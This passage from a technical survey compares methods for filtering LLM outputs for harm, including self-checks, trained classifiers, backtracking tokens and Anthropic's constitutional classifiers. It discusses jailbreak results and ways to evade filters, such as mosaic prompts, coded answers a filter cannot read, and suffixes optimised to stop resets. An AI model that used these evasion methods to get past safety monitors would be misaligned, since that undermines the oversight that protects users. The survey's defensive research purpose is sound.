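*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) reduces the amount of text that a system has to rewrite. A separate guard model, such as Llama Guard 3, checks the answer each time the writing model completes a claim, which is roughly a sentence. A claim ends when it has reached a minimum length and a full stop or new line is sufficiently likely as the next token. If the guard model classifies the text as unsafe, the software deletes the last claim and the writing model tries again. If it keeps failing at the same place, the software slightly alters the writing model's stored calculations to push it towards something different.

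Replacing only a rejected claim can require generating much less text than restarting the whole answer. If an answer has ten claims and the guard model rejects each new claim with a probability of 20%, a system that checks only complete answers succeeds about 11% of the time and needs more than nine full attempts on average. A system that replaces one claim at a time needs an average of 1.25 attempts per claim, so it generates the equivalent of 1.25 full answers.

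The theory behind the method assumes that one unsafe claim makes the whole answer unsafe, which is reasonable for most dangerous instructions. But if an answer states a stereotype in one sentence and refutes it in the next, the method could remove the first sentence even though the complete answer is harmless.

Kang and colleagues measured about 7 seconds per answer. When the guard model stored its calculations for claims it had already approved, the time fell to less than 5 seconds. Writing ten complete answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher average risk. The researchers don't report the time for an answer without any check, so these figures don't show how much delay the checks add.

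### Making the check part of the writing

In SafeSpec, the safety check requires almost no extra processing. The system already uses a form of speculative decoding, in which a small model writes each step and a large model processes it to rate its quality. The safety judge reuses the internal state that the large model produces while processing the step.

On ordinary mathematics and science questions, the complete system with Qwen3-32B ran 2.06 times as fast as the large model alone, which had no safety check. The same speed-up method without the check ran 2.14 times as fast, so the check reduced speed by about 4%. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the speed-up was 1.76 times with the check and 1.81 times without it.

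The speed comes from letting a smaller model do much of the writing, which also lowers accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 58% for Qwen3-32B alone to 52% with SafeSpec. Most of this loss came from the speed-up method, which scored 53% without the safety check. On school mathematics, accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%.

SafeSpec's delay also depends on the kind of request. Ordinary questions triggered an average of 0.04 flags each, so it rarely had to rewrite anything. Jailbreak attempts triggered 3.81, and each flag led to a new round of sampling, so SafeSpec ran at 0.87 times the speed of the large model alone. Its speed on XSTest's safe but dangerous-sounding questions fell in between, at 1.83 times that of the large model. Unlike RAIN, which searches at every piece of every answer, SafeSpec does most of its extra work on requests that look like attacks.

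## Can the same model be trusted to judge its own output?

A fast check is of little use if the model misses the harm in its own drafts. In self-screening, the same weights usually write the response and check it for harm. If the model can recognise a harmful draft, it seems odd that it wrote one, and if it can't, asking it to check may not help.

### Why checking can be easier than writing

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, consider mistakes in general. They argue that a model may still find mistakes it has made, because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. In one of their test tasks, a model has to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause holds. With nine variables there are 512 possible combinations, and a correct one may be hard to find, but the model can reject a wrong one by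 finding a single clause that fails.

Detecting harm in an answer can be easier than writing a safe one. To write a safe answer of 20 sentences, a model has to avoid harm in all of them, but a filter can reject a harmful answer after detecting harm in one.

Checking the draft in a new context, without the user's prompt, removes much of what misled the model but doesn't supply missing knowledge. If a model has no information about the safe dose of a medicine, it can't determine whether the dose in a draft is too high.

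### Can models tell when their answers are wrong?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether models can judge their own answers to questions with right and wrong answers, including trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. They used four of Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then read the question and its answer and chose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers called the probability of the first option P(True). The method is close to self-diagnosis, except that the model judges correctness instead of toxicity.

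Larger models were almost always better at judging their own answers. When the largest model assigned a probability above 50% to its answer being true (its P(True)), that answer was far more likely to be correct than its average answer. This gap grew with model size, which suggests that models' ability to check answers was improving faster than their ability to produce them.

The models needed some help to judge their own answers well. Without worked examples in the context, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. (In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers rated 70% likely to be true are correct.) Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the models separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question before it judged one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. A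 harm filter could compare a draft with other drafts in the same way, but the service would have to generate the other drafts first.

The most important result for self-screening is that models of every size could more easily judge answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between what it classifies as right and wrong, or that the model may be overconfident about them. A model seldom writes an answer it would rate as plainly false, so its false answers tend to be ones it would rate as plausible.

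Safety training probably has a similar effect on harmful drafts. A chat model refuses most requests it recognises as harmful, so the harmful drafts it still writes without being jailbroken should include many that it doesn't recognise as harmful.

Training with human feedback (RLHF) can also distort a model's stated confidence. One of Anthropic's RLHF models seemed very poorly calibrated, but dividing its raw scores by 2.5 (a temperature of 2.5) largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, this correction lowers a probability of 99% to about 86%. A developer who blocks drafts above a chosen probability of harm may need a similar correction.

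### Recognising a flaw without naming it

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied summaries that answer a question about a passage, such as what a story's setting is. They trained each model to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. Because one model learned all three tasks, it should have been able to detect any mistake when critiquing a summary that it could detect when writing one.

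Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest models'. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and sorting words, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider it a general rule.

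They then compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and poor answers, and critiquing an answer. If a model discriminates better than it generates, it can identify some of its own poor answers, and a filter can use those judgments to reject them. If it discriminates better than it critiques, it can identify poor answers whose flaws it can't explain to a person.

The researchers found no clear sign that models' ability to critique was catching up with their ability to discriminate as they grew. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that was missing from their critiques. A critique-and-revision loop could therefore miss a fault that the same model would have flagged in a yes-or-no check. The researchers measured discrimination by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", which can reflect signs of a fault that the model wouldn't mention in a written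 critique.

Imperfect critiques can still help human reviewers. In one study, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they saw a model's critiques. Moderators who review flagged drafts might benefit similarly, although a missing detail in a summary is very different from a dangerous instruction.

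### Shared weights and shared errors

A second check adds the most protection when it fails on different drafts from the first. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is

P(harmful draft) · P(filter misses it | harmful draft)

Suppose a model writes harmful drafts for 10% of test requests, and its filter misses 2% of a separate collection of harmful texts. If the two kinds of error are independent, the filter also misses 2% of the model's own harmful drafts, so harmful answers reach the user for 0.10 · 0.02 = 0.2% of requests. But if the filter misses 40% of those drafts, the rate is 0.10 · 0.40 = 4%, which is 20 times as high.

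The 2% may be accurate for the separate collection but a poor estimate of how often the filter misses this model's own harmful drafts. Suppose the model writes 100 such drafts, 61 because of a jailbreak and 39 because it lacks the information needed to recognize the danger. A filter with the same weights might miss only one of the 61 but all of the 39, which gives the 40%. For example, a model that lacks the information that two cleaning products release a toxic gas when mixed may recommend mixing them and then approve its own advice.

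In tests of complete systems, dividing the attack success rate with the filter by the rate without it gives a rough estimate of the share of the model's own harmful drafts that the filter missed. Zhao and colleagues' averages give 29% (20 / 69) for Qwen2.5 and 7% (6 / 88) for Mistral. The *SafeDecoding* results give 29% (24 / 83) for Vicuna. Phute and colleagues had found that models missed only 2% to 4% of their own harmful responses.

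The higher rates don't prove that shared weights caused them, since some of the attacks produced drafts that would be hard for any filter to classify, such as nested stories. To separate the two causes, researchers could give the same drafts to an equally capable model with different weights and see whether it missed fewer of them. The closest evidence is from Brown and colleagues, who found that small open models mostly caught answers to suffix attacks as well as GPT-4 did. At least for that attack, sharing weights with the model that wrote the draft seems to have done little harm.

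### How accurate was RAIN's judge?

RAIN uses the model's judgement many times in every answer, so its success might suggest the judgement is good. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' verdicts on answers to the Helpful and Harmless questions with GPT-4's. The last column of the table shows how much RAIN reduced harmful answers, calculated from the harmlessness rates with and without it.

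| Model | Accuracy of self-evaluation | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 14% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 52% | 29% |
| LLaMA 13B | 60% | – |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 61% | 81% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 83% |
| LLaMA 65B | 84% | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 98% | – |

Accuracy rose steeply with model size, but size wasn't the only factor. LLaMA 2 70B made one eighth as many errors as the slightly smaller LLaMA 65B.

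RAIN can remove four fifths of the harmful answers with a judge that is only 61% accurate because it averages many verdicts. Suppose RAIN is choosing between two openings, one that leads to harmless text and one that leads to harmful text. Each verdict scores 1 for harmless and −1 for harmful. Suppose also that the judge has the same accuracy, a, on both kinds of text. The average score then tends towards 2a − 1 for the harmless opening and 1 − 2a for the harmful one. At 61%, these are 0.22 and −0.22. Single scores vary much more than that, so the difference becomes clear only gradually, as RAIN averages over many continuations.

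The next table gives the approximate chance that the harmless opening has the higher average, with ties decided at random.

| Accuracy of one verdict | 1 verdict per opening | 10 verdicts per opening | 100 verdicts per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 57% | 71% |
| 61% | 61% | 84% | over 99% |
| 81% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |

This fits the small gains of the 7B models, which would need hundreds of verdicts to make one reliable choice. The calculation assumes the errors are independent. If a model consistently mistakes one kind of harmful text for harmless, every continuation of that kind gets a good score, and more verdicts only add support for the wrong choice.

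Accuracy alone also describes these judges poorly. LLaMA 30B answered 82% of the questions harmlessly in ordinary generation. If the judged answers had the same mix, a judge that always answered "harmless" would have been right 82% of the time, slightly more often than LLaMA 30B was when judging. On the same assumption, always answering "harmless" would have been right 64% of the time for LLaMA 7B, while the model's own judgments were right 52% of the time.

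LLaMA 30B's verdicts may still be useful. A judge that flags 90% of the harmful answers and 21% of the harmless ones would also have an accuracy of 81% on this mix, and its verdicts would be very useful to a search. But if the same judge were used as a filter to block drafts, it would withhold about a fifth of the harmless answers. A judge can therefore be accurate enough for RAIN but not for a self-examination filter. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so the balance between missed harmful answers and wrongly flagged harmless ones isn't known.

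### Can models notice broken rules?

People and models can disagree about what is harmful, which makes every measurement of a harm filter uncertain. Mu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?*, avoided this problem by using rules that a short computer program can check. In one of their 15 scenarios, a model has to keep a secret key from the user. The researchers tried to make models break the rules with tricks such as reinterpreting a rule or setting the conversation inside a story. Every model they tested failed often, including the best, GPT-4, which failed 255 of 870 handwritten tests.

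The researchers then tested whether models could at least notice violations. They collected 1,098 pairs of user messages and responses from their earlier tests and had each model label each pair "pass" or "fail". The table shows results for five of the 13 models. The rates for responses that followed the rules are estimated from the published precision.

| Model | Violations flagged | Rule-following responses flagged | Accuracy |
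|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | about 30% | 82.1% |
| Claude 2 | 82% | about 38% | 71.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75% | about 43% | 65.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 94.5% | about 89% | 52.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | about 24% | 47.7% |

The test set was balanced, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Vicuna 7B caught as many violations as GPT-4, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Llama 2 7B flagged little and did worse than chance, yet the same model wrongly flagged many harmless texts when Phute and colleagues asked it about harm. A model's tendency to say yes or no evidently depends on the question, so results for one question don't carry over to another. The format may also have put Llama 2 at a disadvantage, because the model sometimes wrote extra text before its verdict.

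Mu and colleagues describe a failure in which a model firmly promises to protect the secret key and reveals it in the same sentence, as in "I'm sorry, I cannot repeat the secret key 'opensesame'." The tone could easily mislead a judge into treating this as a refusal.

The judged responses came from various models, so the test measured how well models notice violations in general, not how well they notice their own. It also measured rule-breaking rather than harm. Giving away an invented password harms nobody, and the researchers aren't sure that models that get better at avoiding harmful text will also get better at following rules. But the test shows that in 2023 most models couldn't reliably tell whether a response had broken a rule, even a simple one that a program could check.

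### Why self-correction can make answers worse

Research on reasoning gives another reason for caution. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review and revise their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback. The revised answers were generally less accurate than the originals. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

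Models can partly distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, but revising the answers they flag as wrong can still lower their accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. On review, it flags 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 right ones. It then revises all 150, correcting 30 wrong answers but making 36 right ones wrong. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.4%, even though it was six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

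If the 100 wrong answers were harmful drafts and the model blocked the drafts it suspected instead of revising them, it would deliver 40 harmful answers instead of 100. It would also block 90 harmless answers, but it would not turn any harmless draft into a harmful one. A filter can therefore reduce harm even when the model judges too poorly to correct itself.

How far the results on reasoning carry over to harm also depends on why the model wrote the harmful draft. After a jailbreak, the model may well know enough to reject its own answer, and a new context lets it use that knowledge. Other harmful drafts are more like a wrong calculation, which a checker usually has to redo with the same skills that produced the error. Recognising a security flaw in a program or a wrong dose in medical advice requires the same expertise as avoiding it, so the pessimistic results on reasoning probably apply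 in these cases.

A model may be an unreliable judge of its own output even for some harm that people recognise easily, since the models in *CRITIC* failed to reduce toxicity when they relied on their own scores.

### Do models favour their own text?

A model might also be too lenient with text that resembles what it would write. Unless the software labels a passage as the model's own work, the model would have to recognise its writing from the text alone, or prefer the style and content it tends to produce.

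*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own writing and whether they can recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model was then given pairs of summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to pick the one it had written.

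All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over those written by people. GPT-4 recognised its own work with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the two stronger models.

A model that prefers its own summary isn't biased if that summary is better. The researchers could detect bias without human ratings because they had both models' verdicts. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7. If both models judged by the same standard, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own with a confidence of 0.3. If its confidence is 0.6 instead, the two figures add up to 1.3, and at least one of the models must be favouring its own summaries. In the experiment, the sums did exceed 1.

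Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, to test whether recognising its own text causes a model to prefer it. After training on 500 examples, both models were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text, and the relationship was close to linear. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of two summaries or counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

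In a simpler experiment, the researchers told the models who had written each summary but swapped the names. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary that carried their own name, but only in one of the two news collections. Llama 2 showed no clear effect in either. A developer can avoid this risk by not telling the harm filter that it wrote the draft.

These results are limited evidence about harm filters, because a harm filter reads one text instead of comparing two. When Panickssery and colleagues had the models rate single summaries from 1 to 5, Llama 2 gave similar ratings to every source, while the two GPT models still showed signs of favouring their own summaries. The comparisons also depended on the order of the options: GPT-4 changed its choice in 25% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 did so in 89%. Also, a model that considers its own summary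 better written won't necessarily judge its own harmful text to be harmless.

Researchers have since tried to separate bias more strictly from real differences in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats the summary experiment with GPT-5 as an outside judge of quality. The researchers first adjusted GPT-5's prompt using human ratings. A model's vote for its own summary counts as bias only when GPT-5 judges the other summary better.

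The same paper repeats an experiment by Mahbub and Feng (2025) on multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions. A program can mark these answers right or wrong, so a model that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one has clearly made a mistake. Mahbub and Feng examined whether replacing words with synonyms, or paraphrasing the whole text, removes self-preference by disguising the writer's style. If paraphrasing does, a service could paraphrase each draft before the harm filter checks it, though this would require generating a second text.

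A direct test of whether a model is more lenient toward its own harmful text would need pairs of texts with the same harmful content, one written by the model that judges them and one by another model. Phute and colleagues came closest, but they used different texts from each model, and too few to detect leniency.

### Harm that no single answer shows

Even a perfect judge can assess only the text it gets. Suppose 1,000 people ask how a burglar alarm detects movement, 990 because they want to choose an alarm and ten because they want to get past one. If they all ask in the same words and receive the same answer, a filter has to treat them alike, even if it sees the request as well as the answer. It can block the answer and fail the 990, or allow it and help the ten burglars. Greater accuracy can't remove this choice, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups.

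Answers that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, a chatbot might know a four-digit door code that it mustn't reveal. A user could work out the code by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is greater than 5,000. Each answer can halve the number of remaining codes, so 14 answers are enough to identify any of the 10,000 possibilities (2¹⁴ is 16,384). A filter that checks one answer at a time may flag none of them, because each reveals little.

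In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) call such requests mosaic prompts: a user splits a forbidden request into permitted parts and combines the answers. The argument holds only if the parts are harmless by themselves and the user knows which ones are needed and how to combine them. This is easy for a door code, but for a difficult technical project it may require much of the expertise the user hoped to get from the model.

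A service can respond by checking the whole conversation instead of just the latest answer. This makes every check longer, and it fails if the user spreads the questions over several accounts or companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where a system's owner controls who has access to what. A chatbot without access to the door code can't leak it, and a service that verifies its users' professions can give a locksmith answers that it withholds from others.

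### Text that a filter can't read

*LLM Censorship* also describes a more basic limit. If a model can write its answer in a code that the user knows how to reverse, a filter that can't reverse the code can't tell what the answer means. The self-examination filter of Phute and colleagues has the same abilities as the model that wrote the answer, but it may still be unable to reverse the code because it doesn't receive the user's prompt, which would contain the instructions.

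A filter can block whatever it can't read. This would cause few problems for most chatbots, since few users need answers the filter can't read. It would cause more problems in a service that handles compressed data, unusual programming languages or languages that the model knows poorly.

Glukhov and colleagues cite a classic theorem that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. A filter therefore can't be right about every program a model might write. But the theorem doesn't prevent a filter from judging most ordinary programs correctly, or from rejecting those it can't verify.

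In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) study filters with limited computing power. They assume, as modern cryptography does, that some problems are too hard for any practical computer. Under that assumption, they prove that there can be models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering a model's outputs is infeasible. They conclude that safety can't come entirely from a filter outside the model, because judging the text can require as much capability as producing it.

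These proofs show that hard cases exist, but not how often they occur. A filter that stops 95% of real attacks is still useful even if a cryptographer could construct an attack that it can't stop. The results are most worrying for a small filter that uses little computation and sits in front of a powerful model. When a model screens its own output, the judge is as capable as the writer, but a one-word verdict uses far less computation than a long answer. Letting the model reason before its verdict would narrow that gap.

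## Is a trained or separate checker better than a prompted self-check?

A self-examination filter uses a general-purpose model without further training. A developer can instead train the response generator to check its own answers, or train a separate classifier. Both take more work at the start, but a trained checker can cost less to run, and developers can train each new version on attacks that got past the previous one.

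Trained or separate checkers are hard to compare with prompted self-checks, because any checker can catch more harmful text by being stricter. A comparison is fair only if the checkers judge the same texts and wrongly flag about the same share of harmless ones.

### Training a model to label its own answers

*Self-Guard* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains a chat model in two stages. The model first learns to recognise harmful text, then learns to review every answer it writes and end it with a tag, harmful or harmless. A simple program reads the tag and delivers only the answers tagged harmless.

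The tag takes only a few tokens, and unlike with a prompted filter, the program doesn't have to interpret a free-form reply. The researchers report that the method resisted jailbreaks without weakening the model's general abilities. The method could also make the model less likely to treat harmless requests as harmful.

Phute and colleagues run their harm filter in a new context, but a model trained to tag its own answers writes the tag directly after the user's prompt and its answer. Any jailbreak in the prompt is therefore still present when the model judges its answer. Training can teach the model to resist known jailbreaks when it writes the tag, but a new kind might affect both the answer and the tag.

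### Erasing a bad start

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024, *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*) add a special reset token to a model's vocabulary and train the model to produce it when it should abandon an answer and start again. The software then delivers only the text after the token. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer answer.

The training has two stages:

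1. The researchers take a harmful answer from an existing dataset and use the classifier Llama Guard 2 to find an opening section that is already unsafe. They train the model to continue this section with the reset token and a safe answer. They don't train it to write the unsafe section itself.
2. They show the model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one, a method called direct preference optimisation. In some pairs, the better answer starts badly, resets and ends safely, while the worse one stays harmful. In others, the better answer is safe throughout, and the worse one abandons a safe start for a harmful answer. These pairs discourage needless resets.

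The second stage matters most. After the first stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful requests and was barely safer than before. After both stages, it reset on 49.9% of them.

The researchers tested two models on 1,033 harmful requests. Unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. On MT-Bench, which tests ordinary tasks, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. The researchers trained the versions without resets on the same data, so the results are closely comparable. One weakness is that Llama Guard 2 both selected the unsafe openings for training and graded the final answers, so the models may have learned to avoid what this classifier flags, including its mistakes.

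The next table gives attack success rates. The last attack is adaptive, meaning the researchers optimised its suffixes both to produce a harmful answer and to stop the model from resetting.

| Attack | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma with resets | Llama 3 8B | Llama with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies a harmful opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Prompt evolved by a genetic algorithm | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
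| Optimised suffix | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Suffix optimised to prevent resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

Resets helped most when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer. As Qi and colleagues described, a model that has begun to answer without refusing tends to continue, but a model that can reset has another chance to refuse at every later token. The adaptive attack did no better than the evolved prompts, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to those prompts' unfamiliar style. They conclude that all the models they tested are still far from adequately robust.

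### What a reset costs

Many resets are false alarms. In one published example, the model starts with a refusal, resets, and then refuses again in different words. But a false alarm only delays the response, because the user still gets an answer.

On harmful requests, resets delayed the first word of the final answer by about one second on average and reduced usable text per second by about 12%. Slightly lowering the reset token's raw score removed most of this slowdown and left safety about the same, but lowering it a lot doubled the share of unsafe answers. On ordinary requests, the model rarely reset, and speed hardly changed.

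These times don't account for a problem with streaming. The model may reset at any point before an answer is complete, so the service must either hold the answer back until then or display text that it may have to withdraw.

RAIN also lets a model abandon a bad start. It needs no training, but it makes every answer take about four times as long. Training a model to do this means most of the extra computation happens once, before the model is used, but the developer needs access to the model's weights and has to repeat the training for each new model. The safety results for the two methods aren't comparable because the researchers used different models, requests and graders.

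Resetting is also wasteful when only a small part of a long answer is harmful, such as a single toxic phrase after pages of acceptable text, an example given in *Backtracking for Safety* (2025). Its method, BSAFE, returns to where the problem began and replaces only the faulty part. In the note to the flatmate, it could replace "lazy slob" and keep the rest. However, BSAFE takes time to write out the faulty passage again. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a shorter signal. The model produces two tokens, one for the kind of violation and one for the number of tokens to go back.

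### Checking the request while the model answers

A check can also run while the response is being generated. *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sends the user's request to two models at once. One starts to answer while the other judges the request. The software holds back the answer until the checker writes "No", meaning that it has found no problem. The check takes only a moment, so it usually finishes long before the answer is complete.

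Strictly speaking, this isn't self-screening, because the checker reads the user's prompt and never the draft. It can't catch harm that the model adds when answering a harmless request, such as the insult in the note to the flatmate. The checker is also directly exposed to any jailbreak in the prompt.

The researchers wrote two versions of the checker's instructions. The direct version tells it to quote any part of the request that breaks its safety policies or looks like a jailbreak. The intent version tells it to summarise what the user really wants and then judge the summary. They first used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as checkers without training them. Then they had GPT-4 judge prompts from a public set of 38,961 requests and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on its verdicts.

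The table shows the share of attacks each checker missed, averaged over ten kinds of attack, and the share of 805 ordinary requests it flagged. Where there are two figures, the first is for the direct version and the second for the intent version.

| Checker | Attacks on GPT-3.5 missed | Attacks on GPT-4 missed | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 88% / 32% | – | 2.3% / 0.8% |
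| GPT-4, prompted | – | 7% / 15% | 3.2% / 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 25% / 19% | 24% / 18% | 3% / 0.5% |
| Llama Guard | 68% | 66% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41% | 40% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27% | 27% | 1.4% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between prompted and trained checkers. With the intent version, GPT-4, the fine-tuned Llama 2 and the original Llama Guard all flagged about 0.5% of ordinary requests, so their detection rates can be compared fairly. GPT-4 missed the fewest attacks. The fine-tuned Llama 2 came close and did much better than prompted GPT-3.5, so a small trained checker can beat a larger prompted one but doesn't necessarily match the best prompted one.

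GPT-3.5's results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. With the direct version, it missed 88% of the attacks, whereas it gave in to 66% when it simply answered the requests. Summarising the request first cut the miss rate to 32%. For GPT-4, the summary doubled the share of missed attacks but sharply reduced false alarms, in effect raising the threshold for flagging a request.

Because the fine-tuned model's training requests were all in English, it often missed harmful requests in Bengali. With the intent version, it missed 57% to 58% of them in these tests, while GPT-4 missed 30% with the same instructions.

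Wang, Wu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned checkers delayed ordinary requests by at most 0.01 seconds on average. The longest average delay for any kind of attack was 0.39 seconds, compared with 1.56 seconds when GPT-4 was the checker. They appear to have timed complete answers, so users may still have waited a little longer for the first word.

### Checking during the model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so it can use them to consider whether a request is harmful without a second call. The first stage of *Self-Guard* (2026), a different method from the 2023 one of the same name, encourages this with two reminders, one in the system prompt and one after the user's request. Both tell the model to be responsible and to avoid harmful or misleading content.

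This check comes early enough to change the answer and needs no training. But the model reasons with the jailbreak in its context, and nothing checks the finished draft. The method is closer to a prompted check of the request than to a separate judgement of the answer. Reasoning can also cause more false alarms, as it did in tests by Kumar, Birur and colleagues.

### Separate classifiers

Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) is a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned to label users' requests and models' answers as safe or unsafe. Its instructions list risk categories, with guidelines for what is safe or unsafe in each. Since it is itself a language model, it differs from a prompted filter mainly in its training. In the results above, later versions detected many more jailbreaks than the first. But such training doesn't guarantee an advantage, since Llama Guard 2 did worse than the ordinary Llama 3 model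 in the tests by Brown and colleagues.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specialised system that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on nearly all requests in a subject. Someone without expertise would need answers to many questions to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less useful to them.

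The developers start with a constitution, here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. The developers then create more examples by translating these, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and fine-tune two classifiers on the results.

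The first classifier reads the user's request. The second reads only the answer and, at every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. A service can therefore stream its answers, although the user may already have read part of an answer before the software stops it.

Anthropic first tried prompted classifiers and had outside testers attack them. Sharma and colleagues say they chose trained classifiers instead because training lets developers fix weaknesses systematically, and because a model that specialises in classification can need much less computation. They don't publish a comparison of prompted and trained classifiers.

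Researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version of a model protected by classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. This version refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical one aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the new version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the refusal rate for real user requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

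One early report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Reading the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that the output classifier couldn't understand without seeing the request.

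Such tricks can make the model much less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference worried the researchers because attackers might find a disguise that weakens the model less.

Anthropic's solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. Phute and colleagues had left the request out of their filter's input to keep jailbreaks away from it. Anthropic's classifiers are trained on many examples of jailbreaks, which may explain why they can read the request without being misled as easily.

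The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair, so the researchers put one that needs less compute in front of it. This first classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the exchange classifier. The first classifier's false alarms don't block anything by themselves, so it can be much less accurate than a filter that works alone.

In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The final system also uses the guarded model's internal state, which the next subsection covers.

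| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found / attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

In a fair comparison, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure comes from an earlier set of classifiers. In the table, the final system refused slightly more requests than the two systems before it, so its main advantage is that it uses little compute.

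Serious jailbreaks were so rare that even hundreds of thousands of attempts provide limited evidence. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, with a roughly 20% chance of two or fewer by luck. Together, the three newer systems had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. This is better evidence that reading the request and the answer together helps, although the guarded models differed and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

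A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, some of them presumably correct. In the earlier example, Llama 2 as the filter wrongly blocked about 90,000 answers. Much of this difference comes from the task, because Anthropic's classifiers look for one narrow kind of danger that few ordinary conversations resemble, while the prompted filter looks for anything harmful.

### A judge built on the generator's own calculations

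The final system's first check is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. These are the numbers that the model calculates inside its network as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

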